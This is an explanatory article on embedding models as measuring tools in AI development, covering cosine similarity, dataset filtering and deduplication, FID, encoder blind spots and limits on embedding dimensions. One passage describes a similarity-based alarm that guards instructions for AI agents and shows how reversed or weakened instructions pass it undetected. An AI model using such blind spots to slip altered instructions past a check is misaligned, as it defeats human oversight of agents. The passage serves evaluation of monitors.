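# Embedding models as measuring instruments in AI development

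## What embedding models are and where developers use them to measure

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network trained to turn an image, text, sound or video into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is a vector called the item's embedding. Training places the embeddings of similar items close together, and the kind of similarity depends on the training. Encoders are used in search engines and recognition systems, but AI developers also use them as measuring instruments. They treat two nearly identical embeddings as evidence that two training images are copies, and they judge a caption to be bad if its embedding is far from that of its picture. In research papers, they also score image-generating models by how far the embeddings of thousands of generated pictures are, as a group, from those of real ones.

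### From input to vector

A digital picture is a list of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google network for recognising objects. A refined version, Inception-v3, still supplies the embeddings for the best-known score for rating image generators. The network takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Each layer combines numbers from neighbouring positions, using weights set in training, and passes the results on. The layers shrink the grid to 8 by 8 positions and increase the numbers describing each position from three to 2,048. The network then averages the 64 positions into one list of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer converts that list into 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object it can name. To get an embedding, a developer leaves off the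 last layer and keeps the 2,048 numbers.

Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers in the embedding. The embedding has one number for every 131 in the picture, so it must leave out a good deal of detail, although Szegedy and colleagues warn that the size of a representation is only a rough guide to how much information it holds. The detail it keeps tends to be whatever helped with the training task.

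The usual way to compare two embeddings A and B is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator, called the dot product, is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, each the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, score exactly 1. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0, and opposite ones score −1. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) adds that text embeddings in practice give values between 0 and 1, and that cosine similarity can represent similarity of meaning only if the encoder was trained with this use in mind.

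*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary when training fixes only dot products. For example, a film recommender might learn one vector per user and one per film, and base its predictions only on the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first entry of every user vector by ten and dividing the first entry of every film vector by ten changes no predictions. But it moves two users at (3, 4) and (−4, 3) to (30, 4) and (−40, 3), which lowers their cosine similarity from 0 to −0.98. The reverse rescaling would raise it to +0.98.

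Embeddings owe much of their popularity to how little computation they need. BERT, a language network from Google, can judge the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, but this takes a separate run for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, it takes 10,000 runs, or about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines. Embeddings can be less accurate, however, because the encoder must produce each vector without access to the sentences it will be compared with. When Reimers and Gurevych tested arguments on topics absent from training, the embeddings' rank correlation with human ratings was about seven points lower, on a scale of 100, than the pairwise method's.

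### What different encoders learn

Inception-v3 is a supervised classifier. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet to predict each one's label from a list of 1,000 object classes.

OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion wrong combinations. CLIP's training therefore optimized cosine similarity, but only between images and texts; the loss never compared two images directly. SigLIP, developed at Google by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for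 Language Image Pre-Training*, has the same aim but classifies each image-text combination separately as matching or not. Both methods assume that a caption written for one image does not fit any other image in the batch. This assumption, which Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect", can fail when a batch contains two photographs of similar dogs, because one caption may fit both.

Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels or captions. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image and to predict the representations of patches hidden from it. The paper argues that a caption only approximates what an image contains, so training on captions does little to make an encoder retain the rest. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents Meta's larger successor. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, has a simpler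 training task. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes hiding 75 percent of each image's patches and training an encoder and a small decoder to predict the missing pixel values. After training, only the encoder is kept.

Sentence encoders embed text as the others embed pictures. Reimers and Gurevych started from BERT, averaged its outputs over each sentence, and trained it further on about a million sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Before this training, the cosine similarities of BERT's averaged outputs had a rank correlation of about 55 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings, lower than that of a much simpler method that averages word vectors. The training raised the correlation to about 75. The architecture had barely changed, so the gain came from the training objective.

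### One image generator, from raw data to published score

Suppose a company wants to build an image generator, a model that draws pictures from written prompts, and has gathered three billion image-caption pairs from the web. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic figures for much of this example. It describes a dataset of 103.8 million pairs, including synthetic additions, built from 2.9 billion raw pairs.

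After dropping small images, the company first filters for attractiveness. It uses an aesthetic predictor, a small model trained on human ratings that converts a CLIP embedding into an attractiveness score. Aubin and colleagues required a score of at least 5.0. Together with the minimum resolution, this threshold reduced their two largest sources from about 2.8 billion images to about 91 million, a far bigger cut than all the later steps combined.

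Developers then remove duplicates. They can easily find identical files by address or file hash, but they need another method, such as an encoder, to find cropped, mirrored or recoloured copies. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues used SSCD, an encoder trained specifically to detect copies. Where two images had a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more, they kept only one, which removed another 5.2 million images. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same encoder on a larger collection, which shrank from five billion images to three billion after the developers removed both duplicates and AI-generated images. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines file hashes with semantic similarity, the approach popularised by the SemDeDup method. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) instead finds duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the pixels, and uses CLIP embeddings only later,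 to sort images by subject, style and place.

Developers also use encoders to find unwanted material. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) collected a few dozen examples of illegal or meaningless pictures, such as barcodes, looked up the nearest embeddings in its data and removed those images too.

Next the company checks whether captions fit their pictures. CLIP filtering keeps only the pairs whose CLIP cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. *Yuan-TecSwin* sets it at 0.20 with a multilingual version of CLIP, while *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses two encoders, a Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2. A company that skips this step may still train on data that was already filtered this way. The MOSS-Image developers added no quality filter of their own, but part of their data comes from the public collection LAION. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP had already filtered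 the two billion pairs of LAION-2B. Others trained OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, on LAION, so its training data had also been filtered with an older encoder.

Training leaves the company with dozens of saved versions of the generator to rank. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the Inception-v3 embeddings of generated and real images. A lower score is meant to be better. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* averages such distances over six encoders, including Inception-v3, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. Its developers used the average to choose between two training sets, one of which had passed through an extra filter that kept 43 percent of the images. The filtered set gave a worse score at all 32 checkpoints, ending at 3.22 against 2.41 for the other set, and the developers dropped the filter. They caution that the score may not be fair when training sets differ.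 A separate benchmark of legible text in images also supported their choice, with a score of 0.52 without the filter and 0.12 with it.

Developers also score single outputs. CLIPScore rates an image by how similar its CLIP embedding is to the embedding of a text, and the company could use it to show customers the highest-scoring of four attempts. The pipeline in *BlendFusion* (2026) can use it to delete computer-rendered images that score too low before the rest become training data for another model.

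Finally, the company publishes its results. Aubin and colleagues report that a generator trained on MONET scored higher than one trained on an equally large random sample of the raw pool. They compared the two on CLIPScore, an aesthetic score and GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear in the image. The aesthetic gain is the least informative, because most of the training images were chosen using an aesthetic score.

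Training data for language models goes through similar steps. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists clustering by embedding as one way to remove duplicate text, and similarity-based methods as one way to select training text.

### Readings, thresholds and two kinds of error

A number from an encoder becomes a measurement when it has a threshold or unit and a purpose. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) draw nearly the same distinction in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. A utility function gives each data point a number, a selection mechanism (often a threshold) turns the number into a decision, and an objective states what the trained model should be good at. For duplicates in MONET, the number is the SSCD similarity, the threshold is 0.75, and the purpose is a varied dataset that the generator will not memorise. The threshold came from SSCD's developers,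 who had found that 90 percent of the pairs it flagged on their benchmark were real copies. Aubin and colleagues then inspected samples of their own pairs above and below it.

Such thresholds do not carry over from one encoder to another. A similarity of 0.5 would easily pass the caption filter of *Yuan-TecSwin* but fall well short of a duplicate in MONET. Fréchet distances differ even more in scale. To average distances across its six encoders, *MOSS-Image Technical Report* divides each one by a constant for that encoder, 56.87 for one and 0.04 for MAE.

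What counts as an error depends on what the embedding is used for. A blind spot is a difference that matters for that use but barely changes the embedding or the score. For example, Aubin and colleagues found that SSCD gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts that shared a template but had unrelated titles and data. Their rule deletes one of the charts as a copy, although such images would help an image generator learn to draw text.

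Irrelevant sensitivity is the opposite error, in which a difference that does not matter for the purpose changes the score. The same team tried to use CLIP to sort images by medium (photograph, painting or 3D render), but gave up because the images' subject matter kept affecting the results. The caption check has the same weakness. According to *BlendFusion*, a low CLIP score can mean that the caption is wrong or only that the image is hard to describe.

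Whether a property of an embedding model is useful depends on the task. SSCD gives an image and its mirror image nearly the same embedding, which helps it find copies but would make it useless for checking whether an image generator had put a cup to the left of a plate.

Both errors do more harm when developers use the reading for selection or training. This follows from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If the imagined company filters its captions with CLIP, picks its final checkpoint with CLIP and then publishes a CLIPScore, any blind spot in CLIP will have affected the product at two stages, and the published score cannot reveal it.

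## Why embedding models miss some differences and overreact to others

A toy encoder with three input numbers and two output numbers is enough to produce both a blind spot and an irrelevant sensitivity.

### Three numbers into two

Suppose three numbers describe a photograph: how dog-like its subject is, how much grass it shows, and which way the subject faces (1 for left, −1 for right). A linear encoder multiplies such numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. The simplest one gives the third number a weight of zero:

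E(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁, x₂)

A photograph of a dog on a lawn facing left, (3, 4, 1), gets the embedding (3, 4), which leaves out the third number, for direction. Its mirror image, (3, 4, −1), gets the same embedding, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. No threshold or later network that works from the embeddings alone can separate the two photographs. A photograph of the dog indoors, still facing left, is (3, 0, 1). Its embedding is (3, 0), and its similarity to the first photograph is 9/(5×3) = 0.6. For a developer who wants to know which way dogs face, the model wrongly rates the first photograph as more similar to the one of the dog facing right than to the one of the dog facing left indoors.

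Changing the weights only changes which differences the encoder misses. For example, the encoder (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃) uses all three numbers, but adding 1 to each of the first two and subtracting 1 from the third leaves its output unchanged. Every linear map from three dimensions to two has at least one direction in which the input can change without changing the output.

Real encoders are not linear, and real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, so a network could in principle compress them without losing anything important. Often a feature survives but has little effect on the similarity score. An encoder that kept all three numbers but multiplied the third by 0.1 would give the dog and its mirror image a similarity of 24.99/25.01, or 0.999. A classifier trained on these embeddings could still recover the direction, but a cosine threshold would almost certainly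 miss the difference.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) offers a way to see this in trained encoders. It uses independent component analysis, a statistical method, to transform embeddings so that their axes are easier to interpret. Cosine similarity is then the sum of one similarity per axis. If 50 axes contributed equally to a similarity of 1 and one of them reversed, the total would fall only to 0.96.

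### How training decides what is lost

A classifier such as Inception-v3 is trained to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart. A spaniel facing left belongs to the same class as a spaniel facing right, so the training loss doesn't reward the network for preserving the direction. It may even reward suppressing that information, since variation within a class makes classes harder to separate.

Developers remove information more deliberately when they use contrastive training without labels. SimCLR, a well-known example, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings, while pushing the embeddings of other images away. The alterations, called augmentations, are typically crops and colour shifts. If the copies differ in colour, the encoder can lower its loss by ignoring colour, so the choice of augmentations determines some of its blind spots.

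CLIP can learn from a caption only what the caption mentions. Someone who writes "my dog in the park" rarely adds which way the dog faces or how many trees are behind it. Even when a caption includes such a detail, the training batch will seldom contain another caption that differs only in that detail, so the nouns are usually enough to match the caption to its image.

### Image pairs that look alike to CLIP

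Comparing two encoders can reveal differences that one of them misses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 with OpenAI's CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2. The researchers called these "CLIP-blind pairs" and wrote questions about the differences they saw within them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

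People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers also tested chatbots that accept images, several of which used CLIP as their visual encoder. A chatbot got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would give 25 percent. Of the models tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that, and GPT-4V still trailed people by more than 50 points. A model can score below chance because, when it receives nearly the same embedding for both pictures, it tends to give the same answer twice and gets no credit for the pair.

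The chatbots also tended to struggle with the same kinds of question as CLIP. When the researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, the scores of two CLIP-based chatbots, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. Mixing DINOv2's output into LLaVA improved its answers about visual detail but made it worse at following instructions.

MMVP shows that these blind spots exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected the pairs for being hard. Their search also can't find pairs of images that DINOv2 embeds alike but CLIP embeds differently.

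### Word order in captions

*Winoground* (2022) tests whether similarity between images and texts depends on how the words fit together. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". An encoder passes the text test if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. It passes the image test if each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image, and the group test if it passes both. Random similarities would pass the text and image tests 25 percent of the time each, and the group test about 17 percent of the time.

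In the subset where both pictures come from the same photo series, people passed the group test 91 percent of the time and CLIP never did. In a subset with symbolic images, people passed 93 percent of the time and CLIP 4 percent. Both subsets are small (the percentages imply 23 and 28 sets). On the symbolic images, CLIP passed the text test 39 percent of the time but the image test only 4 percent, far below chance, probably because one of the two pictures usually had the higher similarity to both captions. That would be an irrelevant sensitivity, since something about the picture would raise its score regardless of the caption.

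Word order does not explain every failure on Winoground. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites findings that 19.5 percent of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5 percent contain unusual text. People passed the group test only 41 percent of the time on a subset that depends on pragmatics, the meaning that comes from context.

Winoground's 400 sets cover so many phenomena that it is also too small to measure any one of them precisely. For this reason, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced a larger benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). In each of its four tasks, a model must choose the caption whose parts are arranged correctly. Several models scored at or below chance. They behaved much like a "bag of words", a representation that records which words occur in a text but not their order.

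### Negation, numbers and names in text

Text encoders have similar trouble with small edits that change a sentence's meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a method for making controlled edits of this kind. Reversing a statement's polarity, for instance by negating it, led to errors in 29 percent of cases, and swapping a word for its antonym also caused many errors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a test in which an encoder has to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Larger encoders generally did better, though the base version of the GTE model beat the large version.

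Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that many of these errors come from wording. Negating an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it in fresh language replaces nearly every word. In Frias's test sentences, a natural reversal shared about 72 percent of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement about 6 percent. Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 resulting comparisons, the encoder placed every reversal closer to the original than it placed any restatement.

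Frias points out that this comparison makes encoders look worse than they are, because it mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording. Frias therefore wrote more pairs in which the reversal and the paraphrase shared the same number of words with the original. On these pairs, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So these two encoders do represent the reversal, but a change of wording moves their scores more. Other configurations stayed near chance on the new pairs.

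One deployed system used an embedding model to compare instructions for AI agents with rewritten versions, and was supposed to raise an alarm when the similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96, and the lowest of the 56 scores was 0.83. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

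In Frias's tests, embeddings missed changed quantities and weakened requirements more often than negation. For each kind of edit, Frias calculated how often an altered instruction scored lower than a faithful rewrite, again with 50 percent as chance. In two collections of texts, the figures were 43 and 44 percent for negation, 16 and 7 percent for changed quantities or units, and 0 and 12.5 percent for weakening "must" to "should". The samples are small (ten pairs per condition in the matched test), there was only one annotator, and the alarm results come from one encoder, so the order of the categories could well differ elsewhere.

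The simplest encoders, which assign each word a fixed vector and take the average, give "Anna sued Ben" and "Ben sued Anna" identical embeddings, because an average does not depend on word order. Encoders built on BERT average outputs that depend on context, so the two embeddings can differ, but nothing guarantees that they differ much. There is less direct evidence on names than on negation. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf text retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that a small additional model can predict which entities are affected. This finding concerns how well an encoder represents a name, not whether it captures who did what to whom.

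Text encoders also react to things unrelated to meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosine similarities for words with human judgments. The cosines were too low for words that were frequent in the training data, even after controlling for words with several meanings.

### When the cosine itself is arbitrary

All these tests rely on the cosine being a well-defined property of what the network has learned. It was not for the film recommender in the previous section, where rescaling the vectors changed the cosines but not the predictions. Developers usually add a penalty on large values during training to keep a model from fitting noise. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, the source of the film recommender result, finds that whether the cosines are well defined depends on how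 this penalty is applied. If it applies to the product of the user and film vectors, rescaling changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are films, one possible solution gives every film a similarity of zero to every other film. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, only one scaling is optimal and the cosines are unique, though it remains an open question whether they are also the most useful ones.

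The paper proves this for linear models but only expects similar problems in deep networks. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem disappears if training normalizes each vector to length 1 before computing the loss. For example, multiplying the first entry of (0.6, 0.8) by ten gives (6, 0.8), which normalizes to about (0.99, 0.13) and points in a different direction from the original vector. The rescaling therefore changes the model's predictions, so training no longer treats the two versions as equivalent. Bouhsine lists CLIP, SimCLR and the widely used sentence-transformers encoders as models trained this way. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds that rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged, but this doesn't change any cosines either.

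The warning therefore matters little for the encoders that developers most often use with cosine similarity. It still applies to embeddings trained with plain dot products, and Bouhsine concedes that normalizing them afterwards doesn't fix the problem. In principle, the scale of each entry in a classifier's embeddings is similarly arbitrary, because the classifier's last layer also takes dot products. Enlarging one entry and shrinking the matching weights to compensate would leave every class score the same.

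A well-defined cosine can still be a poor measure of similarity. CLIP normalizes its embeddings, but its training loss never compares two images directly, and CLIP gave similarities above 0.95 to the "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of visibly different images.

Cosine similarities can also bunch together near 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although their second entries, the only ones that differ, are opposite. Many text encoders likewise produce embeddings that share a large component, a property called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

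### What a fixed number of dimensions can represent

The second geometric limit would hold even with perfect training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search systems that return the k documents whose embeddings are most similar to that of a query. Suppose users may ask for any possible set of k documents out of n, and every wanted document has to beat every unwanted one by a gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

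d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is about packing. Two queries that call for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because each has to favour some document that the other has to reject. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit into the available space. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions. Every set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 takes 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

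To test this in practice, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles listing what people like. Each query, such as "Who likes quokkas?", has exactly two right answers. The encoders they tested, including some of the best available, returned less than 20 percent of the right answers in their top 100 results. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, Google's Gemini Embeddings returned about 10 percent, while BM25, a traditional keyword method, returned nearly 90 percent.

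Later work has largely rejected the number of dimensions as the reason. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough if each query has at most k right answers, which makes five enough for LIMIT. However, the theorem allows the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers to be extremely small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a dataset of LIMIT's size, the theorem's construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰, which would be lost to rounding. But the paper also proves that almost the largest possible gap needs a number of dimensions that grows only with k times the logarithm of n. This helps explain why about a thousand dimensions work for very large collections.

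Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much retrieval could improve with existing document embeddings. They took the stored document vectors for 20 datasets and calculated, for each query, a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the right documents, while trained encoders rarely got above 50 percent. The 95 percent figure is an upper limit because the calculation used the answers. Even so, the gap shows that most of the failure lies in how encoders learn to embed queries.

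The studies disagree about how much extra training helps. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on examples similar to LIMIT's, and the share of LIMIT's correct answers that it ranked in the top ten rose from almost zero to 2.8 percent. S and colleagues raised that share from about 1 to about 40 percent, but their encoder's score on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, then fell by more than 40 percent.

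For measurement, this limit is less worrying than the blind spots that come from training. A duplicate search looks for each item's nearest neighbours and never has to return arbitrary sets. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) is closer to what developers do, because it concerns judgments of the form "A is more like B than like C". If representing these judgments faithfully takes D dimensions, embeddings with fewer than a certain fraction of D may get no more than half of them right. This is a worst-case result, and real similarity judgments may be much more orderly.

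### What newer encoders do better

Newer image encoders have reduced some of CLIP's blind spots. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also includes a test in which an encoder matches two images with two captions. The test has 15 image pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. The table gives the percentage of pairs that OpenAI's CLIP and three later relatives (SigLIP, DFN and EVA02) matched correctly, for six of the nine kinds and overall.

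| Kind of difference | OpenAI CLIP | SigLIP | DFN | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Counting | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Position | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| State or condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| All nine kinds | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

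*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger networks and more data helped only with state and colour. SigLIP and DFN also did much better on viewpoint, although each pair counts for 6.7 points, so small differences in score mean little. All four models remained poor at orientation and position. Size alone doesn't explain the gains, since EVA02 has almost six times as many parameters as SigLIP but scored lower overall. Some of the improvement may also come from how the test was made, because the researchers started from pairs on which OpenAI's CLIP had failed.

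For text, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training of MPNet, a common sentence encoder, on examples of negation and hedging. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* reweights the entries of existing embeddings instead of retraining the encoder. A stronger encoder isn't always enough. The encoder mxbai was one of the two best on matched sentences, but when Frias put it into the alarm system, it did no better than chance on instructions from a separate writing session.

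The largest gains come from multi-vector encoders, which keep one vector for each word or part of a word instead of a single vector for the whole text. To compare a query with a document, they find the document's best match for each query vector and add up the similarities. Wikum and colleagues trained one such encoder on LIMIT, and it found 99.8 percent of the answers to new queries, against 6.8 percent for a much larger single-vector encoder. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some retrieval tasks a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives the intuitive reason that two items can get a high similarity from their overall content even if a decisive local detail differs. Multi-vector comparison needs more storage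 and computation, and it doesn't improve the usual duplicate searches and Fréchet distances, because they take one vector per item.

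## Removing near-duplicates by embedding similarity

Web datasets contain many copies of the same picture or page, and a model that trains on all of them uses computation on material it has already learned. A file hash finds only exact copies, so *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to search for semantic duplicates, which have the same content but different pixels or words. Examples are two crops of one photograph, or two sentences that differ only in a few synonyms. Abbas and colleagues distinguish these from merely redundant pairs, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks, but both kinds are scored on the same scale and only the choice of threshold separates them.

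### The procedure step by step

SemDeDup starts by embedding every item. For images, Abbas and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder and ignored the captions. For text, they used a small, 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a language model from Meta, and took its output at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each document.

The next step is clustering, which saves computation. Comparing each of the 440 million images in LAION-440M, a subset of the public LAION collection, with every other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ similarity calculations. Abbas and colleagues first grouped the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm starts with k provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members. They used 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for text. Comparing images only within their own cluster reduced the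 number of calculations to about 4.6 × 10¹². This misses near-duplicates in different clusters, but that seems to matter little. The accuracy of the model they later trained varied by only about half a percentage point across cluster counts from 10,000 to 70,000.

Within each cluster, the method computes the cosine similarity of every pair of items and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates. It then keeps one item from each group of duplicates, by default the one least similar to the cluster's centre. Keeping a random item worked equally well, and keeping the most central one was only 0.2 points worse.

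A method that treats linked pairs as one group can remove images whose similarity to the one it keeps is below the threshold. Two images that each have a similarity of 0.9 to a third may have a similarity as low as 0.62 to each other. If 0.9 meets the threshold, the method keeps only one of the three.

Abbas and colleagues chose their threshold according to how much data they wanted to keep, rather than by checking which pairs were real copies. They tried thresholds on a tenth of the clusters and adjusted until the size was right. A threshold of 0.97 left 72 percent of LAION-440M, 0.876 left half, and 0.74 left a fifth. A threshold chosen this way may not separate copies from images that are merely similar.

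### What the first experiments found

Thirty percent of the images in LAION-440M had at least one duplicate at a similarity threshold of about 0.999. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

Abbas and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on the full set and on reduced ones. The model trained on all the data recognised 68.74 percent of ImageNet pictures without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The model trained on the deduplicated half reached 68.27 percent in half as many training steps, and its average score over 24 tasks was slightly higher (54.59 percent against 54.12). Training on the same half for 75 percent of the original number of steps raised ImageNet accuracy to 69.21 percent. Deleting data at random reduced performance much more than deduplication did. Deduplication took about one percent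 of the computing time needed for training.

These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. With 63 percent of the data left, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits but fell by 6.4 points on RESISC45, a collection of aerial and satellite photographs. CLIP may produce embeddings that are too similar for photographs of different places, which would lead SemDeDup to delete too many of them, but Abbas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

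They tested whether the choice of encoder matters by replacing a CLIP trained on LAION with OpenAI's original. The resulting models had almost identical ImageNet accuracy, 66.90 and 66.96 percent. This suggests that the encoder's training data matters little, but it is weaker evidence about blind spots, which the two encoders may share because both learned by matching images with captions. A similarity threshold of 0.876 would treat all the CLIP-blind pairs from the previous section as duplicates.

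The gains for text were smaller. The usual way to find near-copies of documents is MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. On C4, a partly cleaned collection of web pages, SemDeDup kept 80 percent of the documents and matched the results of such a method, which kept 96 percent. Training for several passes over the smaller set saved 10 to 15 percent of the computation.

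### D4 and the removal of typical items

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) adds a step that also deletes items for being too typical. It first runs SemDeDup on a collection of web pages and keeps 75 percent of them. It then clusters the remaining pages again and deletes those closest to the cluster centres. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that training on less typical examples was more efficient.

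The second clustering is important because web pages made from a template form very dense clusters. Tirumala and colleagues found, for example, many automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes. Such pages pull cluster centres towards them, so a page's distance from a centre may reflect its resemblance to a template more than how typical it is of its subject. Leaving out the second clustering made the trained models significantly worse.

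The largest D4 experiment used language models with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on D4's selection, a quarter of the available pages, needed 20 percent fewer training steps to predict text as well as the baseline model. By the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 tasks was about 2 percent higher. The shorter training saved roughly 4,300 GPU hours, though computing the embeddings took 888 GPU hours.

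The baseline data had already been deduplicated with MinHash, but with lenient settings, and Tirumala and colleagues suspect that stricter settings would make the SemDeDup step less necessary. The models trained on selected data also became worse at predicting ordinary web pages, although they improved on most other text. Of the text used for testing, the web pages most resembled the deleted training pages.

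The encoder also introduced errors. Tirumala and colleagues used OPT's output at the last token, so the embeddings depended heavily on how a document ended. They warn that thousands of Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects might end up in one cluster if someone added the same email to the end of each. This sensitivity to text that is irrelevant to a document's subject is nevertheless useful for finding templates.

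D4 also tested two popular sentence encoders, which read only the first few hundred tokens of a page. With these encoders, the method deleted a disproportionate number of long documents, perhaps because the encoders had been trained on short sentence pairs and gave all long inputs similar embeddings. The sentence encoders still produced better results than OPT in experiments with small language models. The one tested with a 6.7-billion-parameter model did worse than OPT, so a developer who chose an encoder using only small models would have chosen the wrong one for the larger model.

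### Current use

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA deduplicated the training videos for Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. The developers reused embeddings that they had computed for an earlier filter with InternVideo2, a video encoder. They grouped the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, compared all pairs within each cluster and kept the highest-resolution video from each set of near-duplicates. This removed about 30 percent of the training data. They also used the embeddings to build a search engine for finding problems in the dataset.

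NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, NeMo Curator, includes the SemDeDup steps for text, so developers don't have to write their own version.

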